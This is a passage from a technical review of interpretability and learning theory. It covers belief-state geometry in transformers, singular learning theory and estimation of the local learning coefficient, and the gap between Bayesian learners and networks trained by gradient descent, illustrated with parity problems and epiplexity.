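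When $x$ is above one third, this factor is negative, so a token's influence has to switch sign at every step. A single attention head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head learned a distorted geometry and predicted worse, while those with two heads, one for positive contributions and one for negative, learned the correct geometry. The final geometry can be derived from the data alone, but the intermediate fractal and the number of heads needed also depend on how attention works.

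### Sources made of several parts

A belief about a realistic source would have far more dimensions than any network has room for. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied one way to represent such a belief in fewer dimensions. They ran three Mess3 sources and two Bloch Walks side by side and combined the five outputs at each step into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data marks a token as a combination of five parts. A belief about the whole system varies in $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, but because the sources are independent, five separate two-dimensional beliefs contain the same information in 10 dimensions.

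After training, about 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. The five beliefs occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. A network of width 480 gave similar results, so lack of space does not explain the compression. Replacing some tokens at random creates correlations that separate beliefs cannot capture. Networks trained on this noisy data still compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps. With heavy noise, the activations later expanded into more dimensions, recovering the lost accuracy.

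This tendency to represent beliefs separately carries over only partly to other architectures. Plain recurrent networks and LSTMs were also closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one, but only narrow plain recurrent networks closely matched the transformer. In wider plain recurrent networks, the variation spread over more dimensions, and in LSTMs this happened at smaller widths.

A predictor can also keep separate beliefs about parts that influence each other. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the joint behavior of agents, simple random machines whose outputs serve as one another's inputs. They proved that if an observer sees all inputs and outputs and starts with independent beliefs about the agents, those beliefs stay independent. When $N$ agents pass messages around a circle, in one of their set-ups, separate beliefs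 take $8N$ dimensions and a joint belief takes $9^N-1$. For five agents, that is 40 against 59,048. Actual beliefs don't fill all these dimensions evenly, so the gap is smaller in practice. With three to five agents, the number of dimensions the transformers used was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs, while a joint belief would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many.

Hiding part of the interaction makes prediction harder. In another experiment, leaving one agent's actions out of the data raised the number of dimensions an ideal observer needs from 8 to about 22. The transformers' average rose from 16 to 27. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any joint process can be described as agents in feedback, so we learn little about a data source from knowing that it can be described this way. Such a description saves dimensions only if the agents are small.

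### What a probe can and cannot show

In all these experiments the researchers built the source themselves, calculated the beliefs and then fitted a probe to them. A probe can recover the beliefs even from a network that doesn't compute them. In the two-state source, for instance, the beliefs after two tokens are 0.84, 0.57, 0.43 and 0.16. Up to rounding, all four equal $0.5 \pm 0.13 \pm 0.20$, where the first sign is plus if the first token was a "1" and the second sign is plus if the second token was. A linear probe would therefore recover the beliefs perfectly from a network that only stored the last two tokens. This is harder with longer contexts, and comparisons with untrained networks and short-memory models help rule it out, but a good fit never proves that a network uses the beliefs to make its predictions.

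Testing that requires altering the belief directly, as Mohammadpour and Franke did. In the transformer trained on two interacting agents, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the activations that represent one agent's belief with those from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original predictions and those an ideal observer with the new belief would make. Some of the sources they tried did not allow such steering.

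The sources are also tiny. Those in the 2024 experiments had three to five hidden states and vocabularies of two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of tens of thousands. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that a hidden Markov model determines everything in these toy languages. Transformers can track beliefs in these languages but may not do so in natural language.

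### Tests on large language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families without further training. They prompted each model with 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, such as "F Q V F Q", and repeated this for 40 such sources. Thirty were new designs that the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The models first had to infer the kind of source from the prompt. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. By then the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters.

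A short-memory trick could also explain that accuracy, but linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled and random beliefs gave extremely low values. The probes were trained on 1,000 positions, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3.5-9B's activations, so they could have fitted almost anything there. The reported scores come from 4,000 other positions, which makes them much more convincing. For Mess3, the activations held no more information about beliefs than about next-token probabilities, as the theory requires, but they held more for the other sources.

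Interventions supported the same conclusion. Balcells and colleagues overwrote the part of the activations that the probe had identified. The models predicted about as well as before when the replacement was the appropriate belief, but much worse when it was an unrelated one. Some of the effects were weak or absent in the smallest model, Gemma-4-E2B. The researchers also chose sources that the models could predict nearly optimally, so the results apply to cases where a model succeeds. Still, the evidence for belief states now extends well beyond toy networks trained for the purpose, though not yet to ordinary text.

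Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text, so a probe can't be trained to predict them. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for belief-like shapes in the model Gemma-2-9B without specifying any hidden states in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson grouped related features and looked for groups whose activity fills a triangle or a higher-dimensional simplex. On a toy transformer with five known parts, the method roughly recovered all five, with an average $R^2$ of 0.61.

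The search found 13 candidates in Gemma-2-9B. A triangle can also arise without a mixture of states, when several features each cover a different kind of context, so Levinson checked whether the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three comparison groups of randomly chosen features did.

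Only one of the five also responded well when Levinson pushed the activations toward a corner of its triangle. The corners seemed to stand for the first, second and third person. The model's continuations matched the intended corner 42% of the time, compared with 36% for the best of the random groups. The position in this triangle was informative only near the corners, not in the middle, where a belief divided between several states would lie.

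## Singular learning theory: complexity measured from the geometry of the loss

Singular learning theory requires only a loss function, some data and a set of trained weights, whereas most tests for belief states require a data source with known hidden states. Its central number, the learning coefficient $\lambda$, measures the complexity of a solution by how freely the weights can vary before the loss rises, with more freedom meaning a simpler solution.

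### Why counting parameters fails

Statisticians have traditionally measured a model's complexity by its number of parameters, $d$. This works for regular models, where every change to the parameters changes the predictions, and the loss curves upward in every direction from the best setting. A straight line fitted to noisy points is a regular model, since any change to its slope or intercept moves the line.

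Neural networks are singular, meaning that they break these conditions. For example, suppose a network computes $f(x)=abx$, where $a$ is the weight into its one hidden unit and $b$ is the weight out of it. Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves the function unchanged, and if $b$ is zero, $a$ can take any value without affecting the function. A large network has many such ways to vary its weights without changing its function, and their number depends on the solution as well as the architecture. Swapping two hidden units also leaves the function unchanged, but this only gives a separate copy of the solution, not more equivalent weight settings near it. The parameter count is the same for every solution, so we can't use it to identify the simple ones.

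### Watanabe's results

Sumio Watanabe introduced the learning coefficient in 2001 and set out the theory in a 2009 book. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Watanabe proved that, under fairly general conditions, this volume shrinks in a regular way as $\epsilon$ approaches zero:

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

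Here $c$ is a constant and $m$, the multiplicity, is a whole number that sets a smaller correction. In a regular model, the loss near its minimum is shaped like a bowl. The low-loss region extends a distance proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ in each of $d$ directions, so its volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{d/2}$, which gives $\lambda=d/2$ and $m=1$. In a singular model, $\lambda$ is usually smaller. A direction along which the loss rises only as the fourth power of the distance adds 1/4 to $\lambda$ instead of 1/2, and a direction along which it doesn't rise at all adds nothing. We can think of $2\lambda$ as an effective number of parameters.

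This volume matters to a Bayesian learner, which starts with a prior distribution $\varphi(w)$ over the weights and updates it on $n$ examples. The free energy of a region $U$ of weight space is

$$F_n(U)=-\log\int_U e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the examples. The lower a region's free energy, the more posterior probability it has. Watanabe showed that for large $n$, up to terms that stay bounded,

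$$F_n(U)\approx nL_n(w^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n$$

where $w^*$ is the best setting in the region. The last two terms come from the volume law. After $n$ examples, a setting keeps much of its probability only if its loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum, and $-\log V(1/n)$ equals these two terms plus a constant. For a regular model they reduce to $\frac d2\log n$, the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between statistical models. The learning coefficient also governs prediction. If the model can represent the true source, a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data is about $\lambda/n$.

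### Two worked examples

Suppose the correct output of the tiny network above is always zero. Its loss is then $(ab)^2$, up to a constant factor. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region where the loss is below $\epsilon$ is a cross that runs along the two axes. Its area is

$$4\sqrt\epsilon\left(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1\epsilon\right)$$

For small $\epsilon$ this is roughly $2\sqrt\epsilon\,\ln(1/\epsilon)$, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. When $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the cross covers 0.8% of the square. For the regular loss $a^2+b^2$, the low-loss region is a disk that covers less than 0.0001%. After a million examples, the complexity penalty for the network is $\frac12(13.8)-\ln 13.8\approx 4.3$, compared with 13.8 for a regular model with two parameters.

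The penalty also depends on the data, even for the same network. If the correct output is $x$ instead of zero, the loss is $(ab-1)^2$ and the low-loss region is a narrow strip around a smooth curve. Then $m$ falls to 1 and the penalty rises to 6.9.

The free energy formula also predicts when a learner will switch from a simple solution to a more accurate one. Suppose the accurate solution has a loss 0.001 lower than the simple one, but a $\lambda$ that is 5 higher. Their free energies are equal when $0.001n=5\log n$, which happens near $n=54{,}500$, though the bounded terms that the formula leaves out can shift this point. With 10,000 examples, the accurate solution's lower loss reduces its free energy by 10, but its higher $\lambda$ adds 46, so nearly all the posterior probability is on the simple solution. With 100,000 examples, the reduction is 100 and the addition is 58, so nearly all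 of it is on the accurate one. If the two losses were equal, the odds in favor of the simple solution would grow as $n^5$.

### The local learning coefficient and its estimator

A single $\lambda$ for a whole model can't distinguish one trained network from another. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore applied the volume law to a small ball around one trained set of weights $w^*$. The exponent in that ball is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Calculating it exactly takes difficult algebraic geometry and is out of reach for most networks, so they estimate it instead:

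$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\right),\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n}$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over weights drawn at random with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac\gamma2\|w-w^*\|^2\right)$$

The factor $\beta$ reduces the influence of the data, and the term with $\gamma$ keeps the draws close to the trained weights. The estimator thus samples nearby weights and measures how much the loss rises on average. If the loss is $w^2/2$ and we ignore $\gamma$, the average rise is $1/(2n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives an estimate of 1/2, the correct value for one regular parameter. For a loss of $w^4$, the estimate is 1/4. With a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,400, so an average rise of 0.001 would give an LLC of about 72.

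Lau and colleagues draw the weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes ordinary gradient steps on small batches of data and adds a pull toward $w^*$ and random noise to each step. One step takes about as much computation as a step of training.

### Checking the estimates against known values

Nobody knows the true LLC of most networks, but deep linear networks are an exception. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row, with no nonlinear function in between. It can only compute what a single matrix could, but many combinations of matrices give the same product, so its loss has a complicated geometry. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024. Lau and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the formula in networks of up to 100 million parameters.

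They also ran the estimator on transformer language models and on ResNet18, an image-recognition network. In ResNet18, each of a higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum was associated with a lower LLC and better test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The true LLCs of these networks are unknown, so only comparisons between similar runs are meaningful.

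The match with Aoyagi's formula was less conclusive than it looked. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out that the formula gives the lowest value among all optimal weight settings, which is only a lower bound on the value at the weights Lau and colleagues tested. Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed weights whose exact local value they could calculate and tried five samplers on them. Every sampler gave the right answer on average at some step size, but plain SGLD did so only in a narrow range, where a significant fraction of its runs also diverged. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, which adapts the step size to each weight, was accurate over a wider range and better at ranking networks by their true LLC. It worked in networks of up to 100 million parameters, but it consistently overestimated the LLC in a separate test on small networks with less degenerate weights.

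### Stages in the training of a transformer

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the LLC to look for stages in training. They trained a transformer with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters on ordinary text and estimated its LLC at many points during training. Wherever the estimate briefly leveled off, they marked a boundary between stages.

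This procedure divided training into five stages without using any information about what the network was learning. Hoogland and colleagues then measured the network's behavior and its internals separately. In the first stage, the network learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second, it learned common longer phrases. In the third and fourth, it built an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. After "the cat … the", for example, the circuit finds the earlier "the" and predicts "cat". The attention heads that look back one token formed in the third stage, and the heads that use their output to copy the continuation formed in the fourth.

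A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. It first learned the best answer that ignores the examples, then learned to use them, and then specialized in the kind of problem it saw in training. These changes also coincided with stages in the LLC, while standard measures of curvature did not show clear boundaries. Other random seeds gave similar stages. The LLC is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in the middle of training has not reached. Hoogland and colleagues used the estimator anyway and obtained stable values when they kept the draws close enough to the current weights.

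The same method works for parts of a network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes two refinements, one that varies the weights of a single component while leaving the others fixed, and one that measures the loss on a chosen kind of data. In the same two-layer transformer, the attention heads had similar curves early in training and then diverged by type. By the end, heads with a simple job, such as induction or matching brackets, had low coefficients, while heads that had memorized many specific phrases, including phrases with gaps, had high ones. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as a measure of complexity, because memorizing many phrases constrains more weights than following one rule.

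### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, generalizes badly for a long time and then suddenly starts to generalize well. A possible explanation from singular learning theory is that the network moves from a complex solution that memorizes to a simpler one that generalizes, both with almost no training loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) tests this on addition modulo 53, using a network with 1,024 hidden units that each square their input. The results are averaged over 100 random seeds.

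The LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen problems rose sharply, even though the estimate used only the training data. The average curvature of the loss followed much the same path, so up to this point the LLC added little to a simpler measurement. After the network had generalized, the LLC kept falling until it reached a plateau, while the curvature started to rise.

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC, but these support the explanation less well than the experiment does. For a network with $K$ hidden units that has learned addition modulo $p$, their formula gives $\lambda=\frac12K(3p-1)$. Here that is 80,896, just below half the parameter count (81,408). For a network that memorizes, they obtain at most $\frac12pK$, or 27,136, because they treat the first layer as frozen. Taken at face value, the formulas make memorizing the simpler solution. The order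 reverses only if the network that learned addition effectively uses fewer than about 340 distinct units, and Cullen and colleagues allow for a smaller effective number. They confirmed by measurement that the final LLC grows in proportion to both $p$ and $K$, but they couldn't check the absolute values.

### Susceptibilities

The LLC compresses the geometry around a solution into one number. A susceptibility instead measures how that geometry responds to a small change in the data. Let $h$ be the size of the change and $\phi(w)$ some quantity of interest, such as the rise in loss when only one attention head's weights vary. The susceptibility is

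$$\chi=\frac1{n\beta}\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\mathbb{E}[\phi(w)]=-\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi(w),\frac{\partial L^h(w)}{\partial h}\right)$$

where $L^h$ is the loss on the changed data. Because of the second form, researchers can predict the effect of new data from random draws around the existing weights, without retraining. For example, suppose the weight changes that hurt one head also tend to hurt the prediction of a certain token. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative, so giving that token more weight in training should confine the head's weights more tightly.

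*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to group tokens in context that affect a model in similar ways. In Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, it found 510 interpretable groups, 50.8% of which matched features found by sparse autoencoders. The groups remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Two quite different methods therefore found much of the same structure, although neither provides a ground truth.

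Retraining is a better test, because the prediction can fail. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-million-parameter transformer on 16-by-16 grids. Each site was occupied with a probability between 0.35 and 0.6, and they kept only the grids with a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. They measured susceptibilities for the sites that must be occupied for the path to exist. The results suggested that the network would learn about paths more easily from sparse grids. When they retrained it on data containing more sparse grids, it did learn to produce connected paths faster, and it learned more slowly when the data contained more dense grids. In another transformer, which simulated colliding grains, a susceptibility changed sign at about the time the network learned to handle collisions.

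### Patterning: choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities predict how a change in the data affects a network, we can also run the calculation backward. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, start from a desired change in a network's internal structure and solve for the data that should produce it. They collect the susceptibilities in a matrix $\chi$, so that a small change $dh$ in the data produces a change $d\mu=\chi\,dh$ in the structure. The smallest change in the data that comes closest to a target is

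$$dh=\chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}$$

where $\chi^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalized inverse that exists even when $\chi$ is not square.

Wang and Murfet first targeted the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter transformer from the work on stages. The calculation identified the tokens most closely linked to the circuit, many of them in repeated phrases. They then retrained the network with these tokens counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, using four random seeds for each setting. At zero, induction heads almost completely failed to form. At four, they formed sooner, and the networks often had three instead of the usual one or two. Someone who knew what an induction circuit does could have guessed that repeated phrases matter, so the experiment confirms the method but doesn't show that it can find anything unexpected.

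In a second, more demanding experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to judge whether sequences of brackets are correct, a task taken from Li and colleagues. The training data leave out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. A network can therefore fit the data perfectly either by checking that the numbers are equal or by checking the nesting. A network that only counts will wrongly accept the omitted sequences, while one that checks the nesting will reject them.

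Wang and Murfet looked for training sequences that affect the LLC of one solution much more than that of the other. Sequences that would be properly nested without two extra closing brackets at the end made the nesting solution more complex, so adding more of them should favor counting. They also generated sequences with almost equal numbers of brackets, which they expected to favor nesting. Both rules give the same answer on all the added sequences. They trained 100 networks on each set of data:

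| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" sequences | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" sequences | 0.497 |

Both changes went in the predicted direction, and with the "almost nested" data all 100 networks learned to count. Wang and Murfet had meant the "almost equal" data to make the counting solution more complex, but the LLC fell for both solutions, and it fell more for nesting. The theory therefore predicted which solution would gain but not why. They suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation. The argument also assumes that gradient descent favors the same solutions as the Bayesian posterior, which nobody has proved in general.

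### Sensitivity to the sampler

The most serious criticism concerns the measurement itself. Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of the same trained network with different values of $\gamma$ and different step sizes, and the results varied by orders of magnitude. Some of this is easy to explain. If the loss is parabolic with curvature $\mu$ in some direction, that direction contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu+\gamma}$$

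to the estimate. With $n\beta\mu=100$, the contribution is 0.495 when $\gamma=1$, 0.25 when $\gamma=100$ and only 0.005 when $\gamma=10{,}000$. A direction counts only if the loss is steep compared with the pull toward the trained weights, so the choice of $\gamma$ partly decides how many directions the estimator counts. Cullen and colleagues conclude that comparisons require identical sampler settings. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) goes further and treats the distance that the draws may travel as a scale of measurement. A curve at one scale can still be a useful diagnostic, but identifying features that persist across scales requires measurements at several.

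The problem appears to be worse in larger models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, report that in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, the standard settings moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions, so the draws were no longer in the neighborhood of the trained solution. When they made $\gamma$ large enough to prevent this, the estimates reflected only the pull toward the trained weights, not the loss.

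Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark partly addresses this criticism by showing that a good sampler can recover exact local values in large networks. It also helps with choosing settings, because it shows that RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD fails obviously when the step size is too large, whereas plain SGLD can return plausible but wrong numbers. But the benchmark's exact values are all for deep linear networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried the samplers on a small attention-only transformer, where they could check only whether the estimates were stable. They acknowledge that no theorem guarantees convergence, since the usual proofs rely on assumptions that fail even for deep linear networks.

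Another reply is that many applications need only relative values. Researchers identify stages in training from the shape of a curve, and they compare ResNet18 runs by which LLC is lower. The retraining experiments, which are the best evidence that the measurements contain real information about learning, don't require accurate absolute values. Researchers who distrust the sampler can use a different measure. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes one that estimates the local volume directly from a small number of samples, without the term that holds the draws near the trained weights.

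### Does the coefficient track circuits?

An informal test posted to an online forum in May 2026 used a network that compresses many rarely active features into two dimensions. The effective number of dimensions in use can suddenly jump from about 1.8 to 2 in this network, though only about a quarter of 20 random seeds produced a clean jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at random points. But the LLC drifted about three times as much in a setting where no such transition happens. The post concluded that drift in the LLC is not a reliable sign that a circuit is forming, though the LLC may help confirm what other measurements show. This caution is fair, but it does not directly refute the work on stages, because Hoogland and colleagues used plateaus rather than the amount of drift and checked each stage against other evidence.

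Ji and colleagues examined the same question in a pretrained language model. They used interventions to identify a circuit that Pythia-1B uses to match nested brackets, which it does with only about 60% accuracy. At 154 points in training, they measured the geometry around each of the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks, considering only weight changes that preserved the model's predictions. The average curvature around a component and the effect of removing it tended to change together, with a median rank correlation of 0.51, but most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. A count of the tightly constrained directions, which is closer to what the LLC measures, was more specific to each component, but it did not follow the growth of a component that already belonged to the circuit.

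This was the first such comparison in a pretrained language model, and it covered one task in one model. Most of the detailed experiments used transformers with 50,000 to 15 million parameters. According to Ji and colleagues, researchers have applied the LLC or related methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers. Kimi K3 is about 300 times larger than that reward model. The definition of the LLC would also apply to recurrent and state-space models, but these experiments included neither.

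### New exact values and bounds

Exact values for more kinds of network would make the estimator easier to check. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on the local coefficient for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. The bound equals the known value when the network has a single input but can be too high when it has more.

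Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, studied networks with polynomial activation functions. Graziani proved that $\lambda$ is still half the number of parameters left after removing the network's symmetries, even at many points where the set of functions the network can compute is singular, such as where two branches cross. $\lambda$ falls below this value where some small changes to the weights, other than these symmetries, have no first-order effect on the function. It also depends on the data: for the network $f(x)=ba^2x^2$, $\lambda$ is 1/4 if the correct output is always zero and 1/2 for any other function the network can compute.

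Cullen and colleagues proved that, in the kernel regime, $\lambda$ is half the number of independent directions in weight space that affect the output. The network is linear in its weights there, so the loss cannot rise only as the fourth power of distance along any direction.

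## Where ideal learners and networks trained by gradient descent part ways

The theories described so far replace the trained network with something easier to analyze. Belief states belong to a predictor with unlimited computation. Watanabe's free energy formula describes exact Bayesian inference on a very large dataset, and the neural tangent kernel describes an infinitely wide network. Engineers train finite networks by gradient descent, with limited data and computation. A result about the ideal learner is useful to them only if these differences don't change the answer to their question.

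### Unlimited computation: the parity problem

Take random strings of 50 bits, and label each string by whether the number of ones in five particular positions is odd or even. The learner sees strings and labels and has to find the five positions. This is a sparse parity problem, and it has

$$\binom{50}{5}=2{,}118{,}760$$

candidate sets. Each label carries at most one bit of information, so about 21 labels could identify the right set, since $\log_2 2{,}118{,}760\approx 21$. A few more make it safe. A wrong candidate agrees with each label half the time, so after 30 examples we expect only 0.002 wrong candidates to fit them all. A learner with unlimited computation can simply try every candidate.

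Gradient descent follows averages over examples rather than trying candidates. These averages provide very little information about a parity because a partly correct guess is no more accurate than a completely wrong one. A learner with four of the five positions right agrees with the labels half the time, the same as a learner with none right.

Computer scientists study this limitation with statistical queries, which give a learner the average of any function it chooses of the input and label, with some error. As Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, finding $k$ positions among $n$ takes on the order of $n^k$ such queries if the error has a constant size, but requires only about $k\log n$ of information. Gradient descent with constant noise similarly needs $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps on any architecture. For $k=5$, going from 50 to 100 input bits multiplies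 $n^k$ by 32 but raises the information needed only from 21 bits to 26.

Other algorithms can do better when the labels contain no errors. Each example is then a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves these equations quickly. Researchers believe that every method needs $n^{\Omega(k)}$ steps when the labels are even slightly noisy.

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of small network on strings of 10 to 30 bits with two to four hidden positions. Every kind solved every problem in at least a fifth of the trials at some learning rate, and the number of steps grew roughly as the bound predicts. A simplified transformer also succeeded, provided each batch had at least 16 examples. In most cases the error barely moved for a long time and then fell suddenly. None of a million trials succeeded almost immediately, as some would have if the sudden fall came from a blind search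 getting lucky.

The gradient does contain a weak signal. Suppose a single unit computes $\max(0, w\cdot x)$ on five bits written as ±1, two of them relevant, and all its weights start at 1. With a loss that rewards agreement between output and label, the first step, averaged over all inputs, raises each relevant weight by 0.19 times the learning rate and lowers each of the others by 0.06 times the learning rate. The gap shrinks as the strings get longer. For an even number $k$ of relevant positions among $n$, it is of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, so detecting it takes roughly $n^{k-1}$ examples. For four relevant positions among about 50, that is around 125,000 examples, while the ideal learner needs about 18 bits of information.

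Extra training time can replace some of these examples. Networks trained for many passes over a fixed dataset much smaller than $n^k$ also learned parities, sometimes long after they had memorized the data.

### What a limited observer can learn from data

To an observer who can't afford the search, parity labels look like coin tosses. Ordinary entropy doesn't depend on what the observer can compute, so it can't express this. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a pair of measures that can. Consider every program $P$ that assigns probabilities to possible data, and can draw samples from them, within a time limit $T$. Let $P^*$ be the one that minimizes

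$$|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

where $|P|$ is the program's length in bits and the second term is the number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The length of $P^*$ is the epiplexity, which measures the structure that the observer can extract. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. If it stretches 256 bits into a million, the string's ordinary entropy is 256 bits. For a fast observer without the seed, its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits, and its epiplexity is close to a small constant. (This assumes that such generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.)

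Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training networks. Their cruder method takes the area between the loss curve and its final value, so data count as rich in structure if the loss keeps falling substantially for a long time. They tried this on cellular automata, rows of on-off cells that change according to a fixed rule about each cell and its two neighbors. The networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. They quickly mastered rule 15 and made no progress on rule 30. They improved slowly throughout training on rule 54, which therefore had by far the most epiplexity. All three would be equally easy with unlimited computation, because one could just apply the rule 48 times.

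In another experiment, they hid $h$ bits of the starting row. The loss did reach the best possible value, but the computation required grew exponentially with $h$, as one would expect if the network had to consider all $2^h$ possibilities.

The order of the data can matter too, even though it doesn't change the total entropy. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the final board followed by the moves. The second order was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. After further training, the models first trained on that order did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging who was ahead. This is one case, and Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful for a given task. Estimates of epiplexity also depend on the networks used,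 although its definition doesn't refer to any architecture.

### Exact Bayesian inference

Singular learning theory is often criticized for describing a Bayesian posterior rather than a training run, but under some conditions the two coincide. With a constant learning rate, gradient descent on random batches first approaches an optimum and then bounces around it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) explains how to tune this bouncing to approximate a posterior. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), the two would match if the batch noise had the right strength and were the same everywhere in weight space and in every direction. Real gradient noise is not uniform. Under squared error, for example, it vanishes wherever the network fits every example exactly, so training stops there, while a Bayesian sampler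 would keep moving.

Gradient descent and an ideal learner can arrive at very different weights, as the network $f(x)=abx$ from the previous section shows when the correct output is zero. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, an instance of the conservation laws that Simon and colleagues describe for linear networks, so a run starting at $(a,b)=(0.8, 0.6)$ ends at $(0.53, 0)$. If both starting weights are uniformly random between −1 and 1, only 3.5% of runs end with both weights within 0.1 of zero. The ideal learner's posterior has 42% of its probability in that region after a million examples. But the network computes the same function wherever $a$ or $b$ is zero, so the difference would not be noticeable in its predictions.

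In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared functions instead of weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent on random batches. In their main experiment, they trained a network a million times on 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and recorded how it labeled 100 test images, which can be labeled in about $10^{30}$ ways. They then drew a million labelings from an approximate Bayesian posterior. The two samples shared 913 labelings, which made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. They found broadly similar agreement for convolutional networks, an LSTM, and several variants of SGD.

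This is good evidence that the posterior predicts which functions training will find on such tasks. But the tasks were easy, with two possible answers and only 50 or 100 test cases. Two learners that get 98% of the images right and tend to get the same few wrong will often produce the same labelings. The posterior also came from an infinitely wide network. Mingard and colleagues cite 2020 work by Wenzel and colleagues, who sampled from the posteriors of finite networks and found larger differences from SGD.

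Joar Skalse, one of Mingard's coauthors, is a prominent critic of singular learning theory, but in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Skalse rejects the common objection to it because of these results. Skalse instead argues that the theory doesn't explain why networks generalize. A low learning coefficient means that the weights have a lot of freedom, but whether the function is simple depends on how the model turns weights into functions.

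A small example illustrates the same point. Suppose a model computes $(1-ab)\,g(x)$, where $g$ is some complicated function. It produces $g$ when $ab=0$ and the zero function when $ab=1$. By the calculation in the previous section, the complexity penalty after a million examples is about 4.3 for $g$ and 6.9 for the zero function, so this model favors the complicated function. Skalse argues that real neural networks favor simple functions because far more weight settings produce them, and that once this is assumed, singular learning theory is no longer needed to explain generalization.

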